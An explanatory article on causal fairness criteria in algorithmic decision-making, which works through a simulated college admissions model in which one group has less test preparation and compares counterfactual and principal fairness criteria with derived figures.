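# Causal fairness criteria and their shortcomings in simulated college admissions with unequal test preparation

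## Fairness criteria and causal models: the background

Algorithmic fairness is a branch of computer science and statistics that studies rules for making decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a place at college. Researchers define mathematical conditions, called fairness criteria, and call a rule fair when it meets them. Some of these criteria are causal, which means that checking them requires knowing what would have happened under different circumstances. For example, a criterion may depend on whether a rejected applicant would have earned a degree if the college had admitted her, or whether the college would have decided differently if she had belonged to another group.

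A hypothetical college has half as many places as applicants, and its admissions committee sees only each applicant's group and test score. Applicants in one of the two groups, the target group, had fewer educational opportunities, including less test preparation, and score lower on average. The committee cannot tell whether a low score means that an applicant is not ready for college work or that she was not taught how to take the test. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) simulated such an applicant pool to examine five causal fairness criteria. They describe the groups as racial, but the mathematics works for any division of applicants into two groups.

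### Admissions rules and potential outcomes

An admissions rule is a function d(x), where x is everything the committee sees about an applicant, here group and test score, and d(x) is that applicant's probability of admission. For example, "admit everyone who scores above 60" always gives a probability of 1 or 0. A lottery that ignores the application gives every applicant the same probability. The college can admit at most a share b of applicants, so the average of d(x) over the whole pool may not exceed b. In the simulation, b is one half, and everyone who gets an offer enrols.

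Such a rule may use group membership directly and set a different threshold for each group. American colleges can no longer do this with race, because the Supreme Court barred explicit consideration of race in *SFFA v. Harvard* (2023). They may still weigh an applicant's own account of how race affected her life, as well as economic or geographic diversity. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2018, enlarged in 2023) makes this point. Its 2023 version is the successor to the simulation study and shares most of its authors.

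The college wants to know whether an applicant will graduate, which may depend on its own decision. Statisticians therefore give each person two potential outcomes. Y(1) is 1 if the applicant would earn a degree after being admitted and 0 if she would not, and Y(0) is defined the same way for when the college rejects her. Y(0) can be 1 because rejected applicants often graduate from another college. Some applicants would graduate either way, some only if this college admitted them, and some in neither case.

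Nobody observes both potential outcomes for the same person. The college learns Y(1) for the applicants it admits and, at best, Y(0) for those it rejects. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, call this the "fundamental problem of causal inference", its usual name. A simulation avoids this problem because the researcher generates both outcomes. A real admissions office would have to estimate the missing outcome from past records or an experiment, and Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge that both approaches face substantial hurdles. They also assume that admitting one applicant does not affect whether another graduates, which leaves out any benefit students get from a more diverse class.

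### Causal diagrams and structural causal models

A causal diagram is a set of variables joined by arrows, each running from a cause to its direct effect, with no loops. In the admissions diagram, group affects educational opportunity, which directly affects both academic preparation, meaning readiness for college work, and the test score. Preparation also affects the score and graduation. Group and score affect the committee's decision, which in turn affects graduation.

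The diagram shows the paths through which group affects the decision. One runs from group to opportunity to score to decision. Test coaching affects the decision through this path, as would any cultural bias in the test. Another path passes through academic preparation before reaching the score. The committee sees a single number that combines the effects of both paths.

Arrows show what affects what, but not by how much. A structural causal model supplies the amounts, with one equation for each variable that computes it from its direct causes and a random term. Here is a small one with invented numbers, in which H is hours of coaching for the test, T is the test score, and A is 1 for the target group and 0 for the other group:

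H = 30 − 20·A + U_H

T = 40 + 0.5·H + U_T

The random terms U_H and U_T average zero. U_H covers everything besides group that affects a person's coaching hours, and U_T covers everything besides coaching that affects the score. On average, members of the target group get 10 hours of coaching and score 45, and members of the other group get 30 hours and score 55.

Suppose an applicant from the target group had 15 hours of coaching and scored 52. Calculating what she would have scored in the other group takes three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) adopts these steps from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

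1. Infer the random terms from what is known about her. She had 5 hours more than the average for her group, so U_H = 5. Fifteen hours of coaching predict a score of 47.5, so U_T = 4.5.
2. Change the cause: set A to 0.
3. Recompute everything downstream with her own random terms. H = 30 + 5 = 35, and T = 40 + 17.5 + 4.5 = 62.

Her counterfactual score is 62, which is higher than the other group's average of 55 because she keeps whatever made her do better than her own group's average. Changing the group label on her application while keeping her score at 52 is a different operation because it ignores the effect of group on coaching.

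A committee that knew only her group and her score could still calculate her counterfactual score of 62, because in this model switching groups adds the same ten points for everyone. It could not do so if coaching helped some people more than others, as in T = 40 + U_T·H. Under that equation, a target-group applicant with a 52 may have had 10 hours of coaching at 1.2 points an hour and would have scored 76 in the other group. Or she may have had 15 hours at 0.8 points an hour and would have scored 68. The counterfactual is then a distribution of possible scores, each weighted by the probability of the corresponding random terms, given what the committee knows.

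All of this depends on the equations, and Kusner and colleagues call specifying them a strong assumption. Step 2 changes someone's group in the model by setting A to another value, but it is far less clear what it would mean to change a person's race, and some statisticians refuse to speak of causes that nobody could manipulate. Nilforoshan and colleagues note a partial solution: studying a change in how the decision maker perceives race, for example by altering the name on a job application.

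### Three criteria that make no use of causes

The simplest approach, called blinding or fairness through unawareness, is to leave the group out of the inputs, so that two applicants with the same score have the same chance whichever group they come from. But other inputs can carry the same information. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to like red cars. Members of one race also tend to like red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour and ignores race will overcharge members of that race. In a linear model, including race removes the overcharge, so in this case blinding introduces unfairness that wasn't there before.

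Demographic parity requires the college to admit the same share of each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two older complaints about it. First, a college could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the admission rates matched. Second, if graduation rates differ between groups, the college cannot admit exactly the applicants who will graduate, even though doing so is hard to describe as discrimination.

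Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds, which requires a rule to accept the same share of each group among people who turn out to have the good outcome, and likewise among people who don't. A perfectly accurate rule always meets this criterion. Making an inaccurate rule meet it can be expensive, as Hardt and colleagues found with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They imagined a lender that profits from lending to borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A single cut-off for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, but Black borrowers who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Equalized odds kept 80.2% of the profit and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds lowers profit this much because the lender must judge every group as inaccurately as the group whose scores are least predictive.

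Legislators have considered criteria of this kind. A 2019 Idaho bill, which did not pass, would have required the risk scores that courts use before trial to have equal error rates across groups.

Equalized odds fits college admissions badly because the college's decision helps determine who graduates. In lending, by contrast, defaults on existing debts happen whatever the new lender decides. Suppose 100 applicants would all graduate if admitted and would never earn a degree otherwise, and the college picks 50 of them by tossing coins. The admission rate is then 100% among graduates and zero among non-graduates, which looks like perfect selection even though the college chose at random. Corbett-Davies and colleagues therefore don't apply the criterion to admissions and instead use versions based on potential outcomes.

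A college also cannot adopt every criterion at once. Mishler and colleagues point out that any two of demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity (equal success rates among people who received the same decision) conflict except under unrealistic conditions, and that replacing the observed outcome with a potential outcome does not remove the conflict.

### Different causes, same data

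Demographic parity and equalized odds share a deeper limitation. Both depend only on a table of groups, decisions and outcomes, and different processes can produce the same table. Hardt and colleagues demonstrated this against their own criterion by constructing two imaginary worlds. Each world has two equally large groups, coded +1 and −1, and 88% of one group and 12% of the other achieve an outcome such as repaying a loan.

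In one world, group directly affects repayment, and the lender also has a record of financial behaviour that reflects repayment plus some noise. The most accurate score is the record plus the group code, so it raises or lowers people's scores according to their group. In the other world, group affects wealth, and wealth alone determines the chance of repayment. The most accurate score is then wealth, and it doesn't use group. The numbers are chosen so that group, outcome and score have the same joint distribution in both worlds.

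No test that uses only those three variables can tell the two worlds apart. In both, the most accurate score violates equalized odds, and the correction is to subtract the group code. This removes the profiling in the world where the score profiled people by group, but in the world where the score only measured wealth, it makes the lender penalise members of the richer group for belonging to it.

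Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, generalized the example into a theorem. They call a criterion observational if it depends only on the joint distribution of the prediction, the group, the features and the outcome. They proved that no observational criterion can in general determine whether group influences the most accurate predictor by a route that nobody has accepted as legitimate. The proof needs data in which some variables are independent because of an exact numerical coincidence that the causal diagram doesn't imply. Causal researchers often assume that such coincidences don't occur. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that they arise naturally when someone designs a predictor, which seems right, since a designer may tune a score until two influences cancel.

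Their real-world illustration is also about admissions. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the women. Women had applied more often to competitive departments, and after adjustment for department their acceptance rate was slightly higher than the men's. The adjusted figures clear the university if choice of department is an acceptable route from sex to admission, but they would conceal discrimination if departments had driven women away. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) therefore treats each notion of fairness as a hypothesis about the causal model behind the data, and notes that statistical testing of such hypotheses has received little attention.

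### Two families of causal criteria

Nilforoshan and colleagues sort the causal criteria into two families. The first, which includes counterfactual predictive parity, counterfactual equalized odds and principal fairness, limits the disparities that decisions produce. These criteria compare either how the rule treats members of different groups who have the same potential outcomes, or how members of different groups who received the same decision would have fared. The second family, which includes counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness, limits the effect of group on the decision. These criteria compare the college's decision with the one it would have made had the applicant's group been different. Path-specific fairness restricts this comparison to the effect of group along chosen paths in the causal diagram.

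Corbett-Davies and colleagues keep this division and fit the older criteria into it. Demographic parity and equal error rates belong to the family concerned with disparities, and blinding belongs to the family concerned with the effect of group membership. They also contrast college admissions, where the potential outcomes Y(1) and Y(0) can differ, with diabetes testing, where they are the same because a blood test does not change whether the patient has the disease. In the diabetes case, the criteria built on potential outcomes therefore reduce to their non-causal counterparts.

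## The simulated applicant pool

Nilforoshan and colleagues generated their applicants from a set of equations listed in an appendix. The pool has 100,000 applicants, about a third of them from the target group. The researchers call it a "stylized example". They chose the constants to illustrate a point, so the numbers don't describe any real college or test. The example became well known, partly because the study won an Outstanding Paper award in 2022 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

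For each applicant, the computer draws six random numbers, U_A to U_Y, and runs them through six equations in order:

A = target group if U_A ≤ 1/3, otherwise the other group

E = 1 + U_E in the other group, and 0 + U_E in the target group

M = E + U_M

T = 50 + 4·E + 4·M + E·M + 7·U_T

D = 1 if U_D ≤ d(A, T), otherwise 0

Y = 1 if U_Y ≤ logistic(M − ½ + ½·D), otherwise 0

A is group, E is educational opportunity, M is academic preparation, T is the test score, D is the college's decision and Y is graduation. U_E, U_M and U_T follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other three U terms are uniform between 0 and 1. All six U terms are independent. The paper gives these constants but not the group averages they produce, so the averages, percentages and score changes below are derived from the equations.

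### The equations one at a time

**Group.** The first equation assigns each applicant to the target group with probability 1/3. Nothing else about the applicant affects this.

Educational opportunity averages 1 in the other group and 0 in the target group. It has no natural unit, but the gap equals one standard deviation within each group, so the groups overlap a good deal. About 16% of target-group applicants have more opportunity than the other group's average, and a randomly chosen target-group applicant has more opportunity than a randomly chosen applicant from the other group about 24% of the time.

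Academic preparation equals opportunity plus a personal component, U_M, which covers everything else that makes someone ready for college. The equation doesn't include group, so applicants from different groups who have the same opportunity also have the same expected preparation.

The test score starts at 50 and rises by four points for each unit of opportunity and four for each unit of preparation. The product E·M adds more points, with the largest addition going to applicants who have plenty of both. This term matters a great deal for the lottery result explained in a later section. Each standard deviation of luck on the day moves the score by seven points. Scores are not limited to the range from 0 to 100, and a few applicants score above 100.

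**Decision.** Each applicant has a random number U_D, and the college admits her if it is no higher than the admission probability that the rule d gives her.

An applicant with preparation M graduates with probability logistic(M) if the college admits her and logistic(M − ½) if it rejects her. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. For example, 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 73% and −1 becomes 27%. Admission multiplies her odds of graduating by about 1.65. This raises her probability of graduating by at most about 12 percentage points, and the benefit shrinks towards zero for applicants who are very well or very badly prepared.

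Each applicant has a single U_Y that determines both potential outcomes, so anyone who would graduate if rejected would also graduate if admitted. The simulated pool therefore excludes applicants who would drop out of this college but finish a degree at a less demanding one, though such people presumably exist.

### One applicant from start to finish

Take an invented applicant called Rosa.

1. Her U_A is 0.20, which is below 1/3, so she belongs to the target group.
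2. Her U_E is 0.5. Her opportunity is 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, which is better than average for her group and worse than average for the other.
3. Her U_M is 0.3, so her preparation is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.
4. Her U_T is 0.4, a slightly lucky day. Her score is 50 + 4(0.5) + 4(0.8) + (0.5)(0.8) + 7(0.4) = 50 + 2 + 3.2 + 0.4 + 2.8 = 58.4.
5. Suppose the college ignores group and admits everyone who scores above 56, which is roughly the single cut-off that admits half the applicants. Rosa gets in.
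6. Her chance of graduating is logistic(0.8), or 69%, if admitted and logistic(0.3), or 57%, if rejected. Her U_Y is 0.62. Since 0.62 is below 0.69 but above 0.57, she graduates if the college admits her and would not have graduated otherwise.

The committee sees only "target group, 58.4", and many different applicants could fit that description. An applicant with opportunity of 0, preparation of 1.4 and the same luck as Rosa would score 50 + 5.6 + 2.8 = 58.4 and have an 80% chance of graduating if admitted. Another with opportunity of 1, preparation of 0 and 4.4 points of luck would also score 58.4, but her chance of graduating would be 50%.

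### Differences between the groups

| | Other group | Target group |
|---|---|---|
| Average opportunity | 1 | 0 |
| Average preparation | 1 | 0 |
| Average test score | 60 | 51 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Would graduate if admitted | about 68% | 50% |
| Would graduate if rejected | about 59% | about 41% |

In the other group, opportunity and preparation both average 1, so the first three terms of the average score add up to 50 + 4 + 4 = 58. The product E·M averages 2, not 1, because preparation is partly made up of opportunity and the two tend to be high together. This brings the average score to 60. In the target group, the first three terms add up to 50 and the product averages 1, for an average score of 51.

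The target group's graduation rate after admission is exactly 50% because preparation in that group is spread symmetrically around zero, so every applicant with a chance above one half is balanced by one equally far below it. The other group's rate is about 68%, lower than the 73% chance of an applicant with average preparation for that group, because the logistic curve flattens near the top and very well prepared applicants gain less than badly prepared ones lose.

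The last two rows of the table also divide the pool by potential outcomes. In the target group, about 41% would graduate whether or not they were admitted, 9% only if admitted, and 50% in neither case. In the other group, the shares are about 59%, 9% and 32%. The groups therefore differ a lot in how many would graduate regardless of admission, but hardly at all in how many would graduate only if admitted.

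The target group's average score is nine points lower than the other group's, a gap of about seven tenths of a standard deviation. So the single cut-off of 56 admits about 31% of the target group and 60% of the other group.

In this simulation, target-group applicants are on average no better prepared than applicants from the other group with the same score, even though they had less help with the test. Among applicants who score 60, average preparation is about 0.84 in the target group and 1.02 in the other, and about 67% and 71% respectively would graduate if admitted. Less coaching means that more of a given score must come from preparation or luck. But 60 is nine points above the target group's average, and a score well above average is more likely to include good luck. With these constants, the adjustment for luck is larger than the adjustment for coaching. A committee that wanted only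 to predict graduation would therefore rate the target-group applicant slightly lower, even though the test favours people with more opportunity.

The score also correlates somewhat more strongly with preparation in the other group (about 0.80) than in the target group (0.74).

### Where the nine points come from

The equations make it possible to separate the two routes from opportunity to score, the direct one and the one through preparation.

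Suppose Rosa had belonged to the other group and everything else about her, including her luck, had stayed the same. Her opportunity would rise from 0.5 to 1.5 and her preparation from 0.8 to 1.8. Her score would be 50 + 6 + 7.2 + 2.7 + 2.8 = 68.7, a gain of 10.3 points. Her chance of graduating if admitted would rise from 69% to 86%, because she would be better prepared.

Now suppose changing her group affected her score only through the direct route and left her preparation at 0.8. Her score would be 50 + 6 + 3.2 + 1.2 + 2.8 = 63.2, a gain of 4.8 points, and her chance of graduating if admitted would stay at 69%. The remaining 5.5 points of the full gain come from better preparation.

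A target-group applicant's full gain is 9 + E + M points, and her gain through opportunity alone is 4 + M points, where E and M are her actual values. E and M both average 0 in the target group, so the average gains are 9 and 4 points. A little under half of the gap thus reflects test preparation that does not help applicants graduate.

That share depends on where the calculation starts. An applicant from the other group who moved to the target group would lose 7 + E + M points in total and 4 + M through opportunity alone. Both variables average 1 in the applicant's original group, so the average losses are nine points and five points, and the direct route accounts for a little over half of the gap. The discrepancy comes from the product E·M, which belongs to neither route alone. Four of the nine points come from opportunity, four from preparation, and one from having more of both. The question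 of how much of the gap is due to coaching therefore has no single answer here, even when every equation is known.

The formulas also imply that changing groups affects some applicants' scores more than others'. In the target group, the full gain averages nine points, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate this variation in their conference slides with three majority applicants who all scored 95. Had they belonged to the minority and had fewer opportunities, they would have scored 80, 85 and 90. Because of the product term, more opportunity with no change in preparation would lower the scores of the roughly 0.2% of target-group applicants whose preparation is below −4. It is hard to think of a real process that would do this, but it affects too few people to matter.

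### What "unequal test preparation" means here

A single opportunity variable represents everything an applicant had access to before college, from good teachers to practice tests. The simulation does not model test preparation courses separately. Applicants with more opportunity always both learn more and get extra points that do not reflect learning.

In reality, test coaching and good schooling can occur separately. A family may pay for a coach who teaches tricks for multiple-choice questions, or a good school may teach mathematics well and never mention the test. The simulation cannot give one applicant the coach and another the school. It also cannot represent a free coaching programme as an increase in the target group's opportunity, because that would also make the group better prepared for college. To study coaching by itself, a researcher would have to add a separate variable for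 it, or at least change the coefficient of E in the score equation.

With a single variable for opportunity, the target group also has no other disadvantage. Group and opportunity affect graduation only through preparation, so nobody drops out because she runs short of money or feels unwelcome. The model also has no direct arrow from group to score, so it excludes test questions that are unfair to the target group for reasons unrelated to opportunity.

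### What the simulation leaves out

The committee has no school grades, essays or interviews, any of which could serve as a second measure of preparation. Grades would be especially useful if coaching for the test did little to raise them, because the gap between an applicant's grades and test score would then suggest how much coaching they had received.

Each applicant takes the test once, and luck accounts for 37% of the variance in scores in the target group and 28% in the other. Averaging two sittings would cut the standard deviation due to luck from 7 points to about 5. Real applicants may retake a test and send the better result, which tends to help those who can afford more attempts.

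Applicants also make no choices about how hard to study, whether to apply or how to respond to the admissions rule. If the college lowered its cut-off for the target group, the same people would apply with the same scores. Later models, which a separate section covers, let applicants choose their effort or retake the test.

The simulation also relies on two assumptions from the previous section, that everyone who gets an offer enrols and that no student affects another's chance of graduating. Applicants with high scores tend to have other offers, so a real college that admitted only as many people as it had places would have empty seats and a weaker class than planned. If students learned more in a diverse class, each student's chance of graduating would depend on who else got in, and no equation for one applicant at a time could describe it.

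Most of these omissions make the problem easier for the college. It knows the exact relation between score and graduation in each group, so any trouble a fairness criterion causes in this pool is not due to poor data. The constants or the shape of the equations could still be the cause.

### Later uses of the simulation

Corbett-Davies and colleagues kept the causal diagram but ran a new simulation with one million applicants and places for only a quarter of them. The numbers of graduates and target-group students therefore cannot be compared between the two versions.

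*Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (Enouen, Sun and Liu, 2023) reused the 2022 simulation, with its original constants, as one of four test datasets. The others were a second synthetic dataset, a blood bank's text-message campaign and an online retailer's referral offer. The paper describes the two groups as having better and lesser access to "test preparedness", a narrower description than the opportunity variable's role in the equations.

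Enouen and colleagues propose comparing each group's graduation rate under an admissions rule with the rate it would have if the college did not exist. In the simulated pool, the equations give a baseline rate of about 59% for the other group and 41% for the target group. With real applicants, they would estimate such effects from randomized experiments, because they consider a full set of causal equations difficult to write down for a handful of variables and unworkable at the scale of a large company.

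## Criteria based on how applicants would fare if admitted

The three criteria that Nilforoshan and colleagues place in the family concerned with disparities all depend on potential outcomes. The simulation supplies these outcomes, so a researcher can check directly whether an admissions rule meets the criteria. The single cut-off of 56, which ignores group, fails all three. The percentages below are derived from the simulation's equations.

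### Counterfactual predictive parity

In symbols, the criterion is

Y(1) ⟂ A | D = 0

The sign ⟂ means "is independent of", and the bar means "among people with". Because Y(1) is either 1 or 0, the criterion requires that the share of rejected applicants who would have graduated if admitted be the same in both groups.

Under the cut-off of 56, about 40% of the target group's rejected applicants would have graduated if admitted, against 49% of the other group's. A lottery widens the gap, to 50% and 68%, because its rejected applicants resemble the whole pool. The criterion requires the two shares to be equal, and it is the only one of the study's five that a lottery can fail. A college with very few places may be unable to meet it, because it rejects nearly everyone and so can do little to change the makeup of the rejected group.

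*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) proposed this criterion, along with counterfactual equalized odds. The paper studies software that predicts a bad outcome, such as child neglect or a failed exam, so that somebody can step in. Checking such software against past records can mislead, because stepping in changes the outcome. In the paper's example, a model perfectly predicts which students will fail an exam without a tutor, and everyone who gets a tutor passes. Tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Some boys whom the model flagged then pass, and they appear in the records as false alarms. This makes the model look less accurate for boys, even though it correctly predicted how every student would do without a tutor.

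Coston and colleagues found the same distortion in more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They trained a model to estimate the risk of another call within six months if nobody investigated the family. In the raw records, the same score seemed to correspond to different risks for Black and white families. But the county had investigated Black families more often, and investigations reduced the risk of another call. Once the researchers adjusted for this, the same score corresponded to about the same risk for both races. The adjustment relies on the untestable assumption that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision to investigate and the later outcome.

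Their version of predictive parity uses the outcome without intervention and applies to people who received either prediction. Nilforoshan and colleagues adapted it to admissions by using the outcome if admitted and looking only at rejected applicants. They also replaced predictions with decisions, which the literature often fails to distinguish.

The best argument for the criterion is that it measures overlooked talent. Records show only whether rejected applicants earned a degree somewhere else. If those from poor families could rarely afford another college, few of them would graduate, and the college's rejections would look justified. The criterion avoids this problem by considering how they would have done if admitted. In the simulated pool, however, the other group has the larger share of overlooked graduates, so meeting the criterion means being stricter with the target group. A later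 section explains this harm.

### Counterfactual equalized odds

This criterion swaps the positions of decision and outcome:

D ⟂ A | Y(1)

The criterion requires both groups to have the same admission rate among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. The cut-off of 56 admits about 46% of would-be graduates in the target group and 71% in the other group. Among applicants who would not graduate, it admits 17% in the target group and 36% in the other. A lottery meets the criterion because it admits everyone at the same rate.

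The criterion corrects ordinary equalized odds, which compares people by the outcome that actually occurred. Coston and colleagues proved that equal observed rates imply equal counterfactual rates only if several quantities happen to cancel. They also gave conditions that guarantee this cancellation, but these rule out any past bias in who received help and any difference between groups in outcomes after help. These conditions seldom hold in settings where people worry about discrimination.

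They then showed that correcting scores to satisfy observed equalized odds, rather than the counterfactual version, can do harm. In a simulation of 100,000 people, treatment cut everyone's risk by 90%, but 71% of one group received it and only 40% of the other. The original risk scores were fair in the counterfactual sense because, among people who would do badly without treatment, the average score was 0.50 in both groups. A standard correction for observed equalized odds lowered that average to 0.42 in the group that got more treatment and 0.36 in the group that got less, which made the less-treated group appear to need help less than the other group.

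In *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova made a similar point with an example of a school district where 40% of minority students and 20% of majority students would fail without a tutor. The district already gives tutors to 60% of the minority students who need them and 40% of the majority students who do. It then switches to a prediction tool that satisfies observed equalized odds, with a 10% false positive rate and a 20% false negative rate, and tutors exactly the students the tool flags. If tutoring always works, these figures imply that the share of students in need who get a tutor falls from 60% to 38% in the minority and rises from 40% to 52% in the majority. This happens because the tool learns from records in which successfully tutored students look as though they never needed one.

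Mishler and colleagues also built the first method for making an existing prediction tool satisfy the counterfactual criterion. It randomly changes some of the tool's predictions, with probabilities that depend on the person's group and original prediction. Requiring exactly equal error rates can make a tool too inaccurate to be useful, so the method lets the tool's designers set a maximum gap between groups for each type of error.

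They base their argument for the criterion on disparate impact, the American legal doctrine against practices that harm a protected group without justification. They treat a system as discriminatory in this sense if people who would have the same outcome without intervention receive different decisions depending on their group. A fair prediction tool prevents this only if, among people with the same potential outcome, whatever else the decision makers consider is unrelated to the tool's predictions and to group. This condition isn't needed when an admissions rule alone determines the decision. The criterion is appealing in admissions because someone capable of graduating should have the same chance of a place whichever group she comes from.

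### Principal fairness

Counterfactual equalized odds treats all would-be graduates alike, including those who would earn a degree elsewhere if this college turned them down. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, proposed a criterion that separates them. Their principle is that a decision maker should not discriminate between people whom the decision would affect in the same way. In symbols,

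D ⟂ A | Y(0), Y(1)

A principal stratum is a set of people with the same pair of potential outcomes. Four pairs are possible, but the simulated pool has only three because an offer never stops anyone in it from earning a degree. The table shows the size of each stratum, which follows from the graduation rates with and without admission, and the share of each stratum that the cut-off of 56 admits.

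| Stratum | Share of other group | Share of target group | Cut-off admits, other group | Cut-off admits, target group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would graduate anyway | 59% | 41% | 73% | 49% |
| Graduates only if admitted | 9% | 9% | 52% | 30% |
| Would not graduate either way | 32% | 50% | 36% | 17% |

Principal fairness requires the last two columns to match in every row. They differ by about 20 points or more in each.

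To illustrate the fault they wanted to fix in ordinary equalized odds, Imai and Jiang describe a judge deciding whether to detain people before trial. Some people would commit a new crime whatever the judge did, some only if released, some only if detained, and some in neither case. In the invented data, the judge detains the same proportion of each of these four strata in two groups, for instance 80% of those who would offend regardless. Yet among people who went on to commit a new crime, the judge had detained 60% of one group and 50% of the other, which violates equalized odds. The gap arises only because one group has a larger share of people who would offend regardless, whom the judge detains most often.

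Principal fairness is most persuasive where a decision affects some people much more than others, and Imai and Jiang mention the effect of admissions on later wages as an example. For about 9% of each group in the simulated pool, the college's decision determines whether they get a degree at all. A college could admit applicants who would graduate if admitted at equal rates overall and still favour one group among those whose degree depends on its decision. Principal fairness rules this out, and it doesn't require estimating what would have happened had someone belonged to a different race.

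Principal fairness does not require equal admission rates overall. Suppose a rule admitted 60% of those who would graduate anyway, 40% of those who graduate only if admitted and 25% of those who would not graduate either way, in both groups. The rule would satisfy principal fairness but admit about 41% of the target group and 47% of the other group, because a larger share of the target group is in the stratum with the lowest admission rate. Imai and Jiang proved that principal fairness implies demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity when each stratum makes up the same share of every group, but the simulated groups don't meet that condition.

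Whether a rule counts as fair also depends on which outcome the college chooses, so a rule could be fair with respect to graduation but unfair with respect to earnings.

A variant, conditional principal fairness, makes the comparison only among applicants who also share some other characteristic, such as family income. Imai and Jiang warn that if the characteristic is a good proxy for group, the conditional version can permit the discrimination it is meant to prevent. The question of whether to condition also arises in *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students* (2025), which applies principal fairness to teachers' school track recommendations. It compares immigrant students with others, while noting that immigrant status in its setting stands in for socioeconomic status. The question cannot be settled statistically, since the answer depends on which differences between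 students may legitimately affect the advice.

### How far the two criteria differ

The rule with rates of 60%, 40% and 25% also shows how principal fairness can conflict with counterfactual equalized odds. Would-be graduates either would graduate anyway or would graduate only if admitted. About 87% of would-be graduates in the other group (59 of every 68) would graduate anyway, compared with 82% in the target group (41 of every 50). The rule therefore admits about 57% of would-be graduates in the other group and 56% in the target group, which slightly violates counterfactual equalized odds.

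The gap can never be large in this pool because admission changes the outcome for so few applicants. Even a rule that admitted everyone who would graduate anyway and nobody who would graduate only if admitted would produce a gap of about five points. If this college were the only route to a degree, Y(0) would be 0 for everyone and the two criteria would be identical. They differ most when the decision changes many people's outcomes and does so more often in one group than in the other.

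The conflict is slightly larger in Imai and Jiang's bail data. Among people who would commit a crime if released, the judge detains 66% of one group and 62% of the other, even though the rates within each stratum are equal. Like Coston and colleagues, Imai and Jiang use the outcome without intervention, Y(0), whereas the admissions version uses Y(1). Nilforoshan and colleagues say their mathematical results also extend to versions that use Y(0). In admissions, the choice determines whether "qualified" means able to graduate after an offer from this college or able to graduate without one.

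### Nobody observes the strata

A college never sees the same person both admitted and rejected, so it can't list the members of any stratum. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2023) proves that in general neither records of past decisions nor experiments can determine whether a rule satisfies principal fairness, however many people they cover. A few rules, such as a pure lottery, pass whatever the strata are, but a rule that uses test scores is not guaranteed to pass.

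If the college admitted applicants at random for years and followed all of them up, it would learn that 50% of the target group graduate if admitted and 41% if rejected. Those rates fit the strata in the table, but they fit equally well a target group in which 50% would graduate only if admitted, 41% only if rejected, and 9% in neither case. Admission would then decide the outcome for 91% of these applicants instead of 9%, yet the experiment would give the same results. From each group's two graduation rates, the college could conclude only that the share who would graduate only if admitted is between 9% and 50% in the target group and between 9% and 41% in the other group.

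Imai and Jiang avoid the problem by adding two assumptions. The first is monotonicity, which in admissions means that an offer never prevents anyone from earning a degree. (They state it in the opposite direction because the decision they study reduces a bad outcome.) The second is unconfoundedness, which means that among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, the decision is unrelated to the potential outcomes. This holds if the researcher has all the information the committee used.

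Write m₁ for a group's graduation rate if the college admitted everyone and m₀ for the rate if it admitted nobody. Unconfoundedness makes it possible to estimate both from records, by comparing admitted and rejected applicants who have the same characteristics. Adapted to admissions, Imai and Jiang's formulas for the admission rate in each stratum are then:

- Would graduate anyway: 1 − Pr(D = 0, Y = 1) / m₀
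- Graduates only if admitted: (Pr(Y = 1) − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀)
- Would not graduate either way: Pr(D = 1, Y = 0) / (1 − m₁)

All the probabilities are within one group. The middle formula divides the extra graduates that the rule produces by the most that any rule could produce. Under the cut-off of 56, about 43.7% of the target group earn a degree. With m₀ at 41% and m₁ at 50%, the formula gives 2.7 / 9, or 30%, which matches the table.

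The simulation meets both assumptions by construction, since a single random number determines both potential outcomes and the decision depends only on group, test score and chance. A researcher who had only the records would also need what Coston and colleagues call positivity, which requires that similar applicants sometimes received the opposite decision. A strict cut-off violates this, because the college never rejects anyone with a score of 70, so it never learns how such applicants do elsewhere. Records from a college that used some discretion or randomness in its decisions would be more useful.

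The division of the pool into three groups depends on monotonicity, a strong modelling assumption that no data could confirm. If the simulation had drawn separate random numbers for graduation after an offer and graduation after a rejection, each applicant's chance of graduating after either decision would be unchanged, and the data would look the same as before under any admissions rule. But only 27% of the target group would graduate whatever the decision, while 23% would graduate only if admitted, 14% only if rejected and 36% in neither case. Counterfactual predictive parity and counterfactual equalized odds use only Y(1), so they don't require knowing how the two potential outcomes are related, though they still need unconfoundedness and suitable past decisions.

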